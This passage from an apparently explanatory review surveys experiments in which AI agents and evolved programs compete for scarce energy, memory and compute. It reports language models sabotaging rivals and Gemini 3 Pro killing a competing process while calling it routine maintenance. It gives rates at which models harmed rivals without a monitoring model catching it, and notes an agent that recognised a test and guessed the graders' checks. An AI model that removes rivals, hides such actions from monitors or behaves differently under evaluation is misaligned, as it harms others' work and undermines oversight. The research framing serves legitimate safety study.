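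When the goal was to maximize the group's energy, the small models donated energy to restart the larger ones. As a result, two of the small models ran out of energy themselves in some runs. The donations were a poor use of the group's energy because the larger models used more than they gained.

### Stealing from rivals and shutting them down

Hansen and colleagues also let agents use 10 units of energy to sabotage a question, so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only the 8-billion-parameter model did this, four times in all, and only when it was working for itself. Sabotage may have been rare because it also took up the agent's turn, and with it the chance to earn up to 800 units, rather than because the agents showed restraint.

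Stealing had a more direct benefit in an experiment that used much simpler programs instead of language models. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) starts with 16,384 strings of 32 random bytes, which a simulated processor runs as machine code. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and is paired with another. Running an instruction uses one unit. One of the instructions lets a program steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of the stolen energy is lost. A program can copy itself only by writing its code over its partner's.

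Programs that could copy themselves appeared by chance and spread, but stealing stayed rare. Stealing drains the energy that the thief and its target both run on, so the thief may not have enough left to finish copying itself. In a version of the experiment where stealing was easier to evolve, thieves made up about a fifth of the population on average. Making theft less wasteful did not clearly increase their share.

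In a simplified model, programs that stole energy took over when the energy gained in an encounter decided which program could copy itself, but cooperation won when the energy held before the encounter decided it. If the same holds for AI systems, they have more reason to steal compute when they can use it at once to make copies. When some places had much more energy than others, populations became simple and poor if any two programs could meet, but stayed more complex if programs met only their neighbours.

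In this experiment, "cooperation" means only that programs never steal energy. They still erase each other to reproduce, so they show no restraint over memory.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, also tested language models in a conflict over real memory. They gave an agent a large file to process on a machine whose memory was nearly full because another program was using it. The agent failed if it shut down the other program and a monitoring model didn't catch it. In one published run, Gemini 3 Pro shut down the other program and treated this as routine maintenance.

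The researchers wrote 20 versions of this scenario and tried them on 13 models. They grouped it with four other scenarios in which an agent can harm a competitor, such as by using up a shared quota. Across all five, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B failed in 48 per cent of cases. Warning the monitoring model about Qwen's weaknesses reduced this to 37 per cent. The memory scenario made up only a fifth of the cases, so its failure rate could be much higher or lower. GPT-5.2 had consistently lower failure rates across the study's scenarios.

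The scenario encouraged the agent to remove its rival. The agent was told that shutting down competitors was a common way to compete on shared machines, that memory was critically low, and that it could not use a smaller sample of the data. It could still have rewritten its own code to use less memory. The encouragement probably raised the failure rate, but counting only undetected cases lowered it. Researchers would have to run the same test without the encouragement to find out how often models would remove a rival unprompted.

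### Which differences come from the design

The experiments gave agents very different amounts of the scarce resource and different ways to respond.

| Experiment | What was scarce | Supply per competitor | What agents could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Units of a shared resource | 0.14 to 0.86 | Request a unit or hold back |
| Kumar and colleagues | Time on one machine | 0.2 machines | Bid, send messages and vote |
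| Zhang and Shang | Paid puzzles | 0.5 a day | Send messages, vote and transfer energy |
| Hansen and colleagues | Paid questions | 2.4, then 1.2 a round | Recommend actions, donate and, in one version, sabotage |
| Jha and colleagues | Energy and memory | 24 units of energy a round | Steal energy and overwrite the partner |
| Huang and colleagues | Memory | Too little for the agent's usual method | Use less memory or shut down the rival |

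Johnson's ratio would predict frequent overloads with five agents and one machine. SCARCE had none, because a scheduler let only one agent use the machine at a time while the others waited. The ratio therefore predicts overloads only when agents act at the same time and nothing queues their requests. When there is a queue, an analyst can use the same ratio to estimate how long agents will wait.

Communication seems to help agents avoid picking the same question when they have to choose separately. In The Energy Society, agents that worked for themselves picked the same question as another agent 12.8 times per run. This rose to 21.0 when they could no longer recommend actions to each other. Part of the increase came from agents no longer using energy on recommendations, which let more of them stay active and pick the same question.

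The studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models cope better with scarcity, perhaps because they measure different things. Mori and Johnson count overloads, Kumar and colleagues count kinds of negotiation, and Hansen and colleagues compare energy earned with energy spent. A model could make many deals and still waste the group's time. No two of these experiments tested the same set of models, so an analyst can't combine their results into a ranking.

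The experiments agree more about fighting. A shortage alone did not lead to constant attacks in any of them. Sabotage was rare when it used up an agent's turn, and theft was limited when it weakened the thief. Language models harmed rivals much more often in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where doing so brought an immediate benefit and the prompts encouraged it. This fits the bargaining theory, in which peace is easier when the sides would lose more by fighting, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to count as a test of it.

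### From toy resources to chips, memory and factories

Some of the behaviour also occurs outside experiments. Kumar and colleagues note that the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident invented conventions such as HOLD and VETO for managing shared files, and they cite a case in which an agent killed another workload to free a resource. However, one agent in SCARCE wrote that it was in a negotiation exercise and guessed what the graders would check. Agents that recognise a test may behave differently when the stakes are real.

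Time on a shared machine is a good stand-in for compute, because nobody can store either. The energy in the survival games is a worse stand-in, because agents can store it and give it away, which makes it more like money than processor time. None of the experiments let an agent buy chips that last for years.

The capacity-to-population ratio is also harder to know for chips than for charging stations. A GB200 rack can run about 850 copies of Kimi K2.6 at a useful speed with 128,000-token contexts. If 1,700 agents share it, the ratio is 0.5. But if each agent is active only a quarter of the time, an average of 425 run at once, and the rack has room for twice as many. Longer contexts would use up that spare capacity. Johnson argues that designers can know the ratio before they ship a device. This is true for cars at a charging station but not for agents that can start more copies of themselves.

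Memory has the closest experimental match, since Huang and colleagues used a real machine with too little of it. The tiny programs also compete for memory, and their number can't grow because each new copy replaces an old program. This resembles a period when factories can't add hardware. But these programs have full access to their partner's code, while ordinary operating systems stop one program from overwriting another.

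These experiments have no equivalent of a factory. New questions and puzzles appear each round whatever the agents do, and no agent can give up output now to have more capacity later. The experiments therefore can't show whether AI systems would attack a rival that was about to grow stronger, which is one of the main dangers in the bargaining theory.

A better experiment would let agents trade some of this week's compute for a larger permanent share starting next month. Rivals could see the investment and destroy it by giving up some of their own resources. Researchers could run the experiment with and without a way to enforce promises, and with prompts that don't mention attacking. They could measure how often agents attacked early and how much useful work the group completed.
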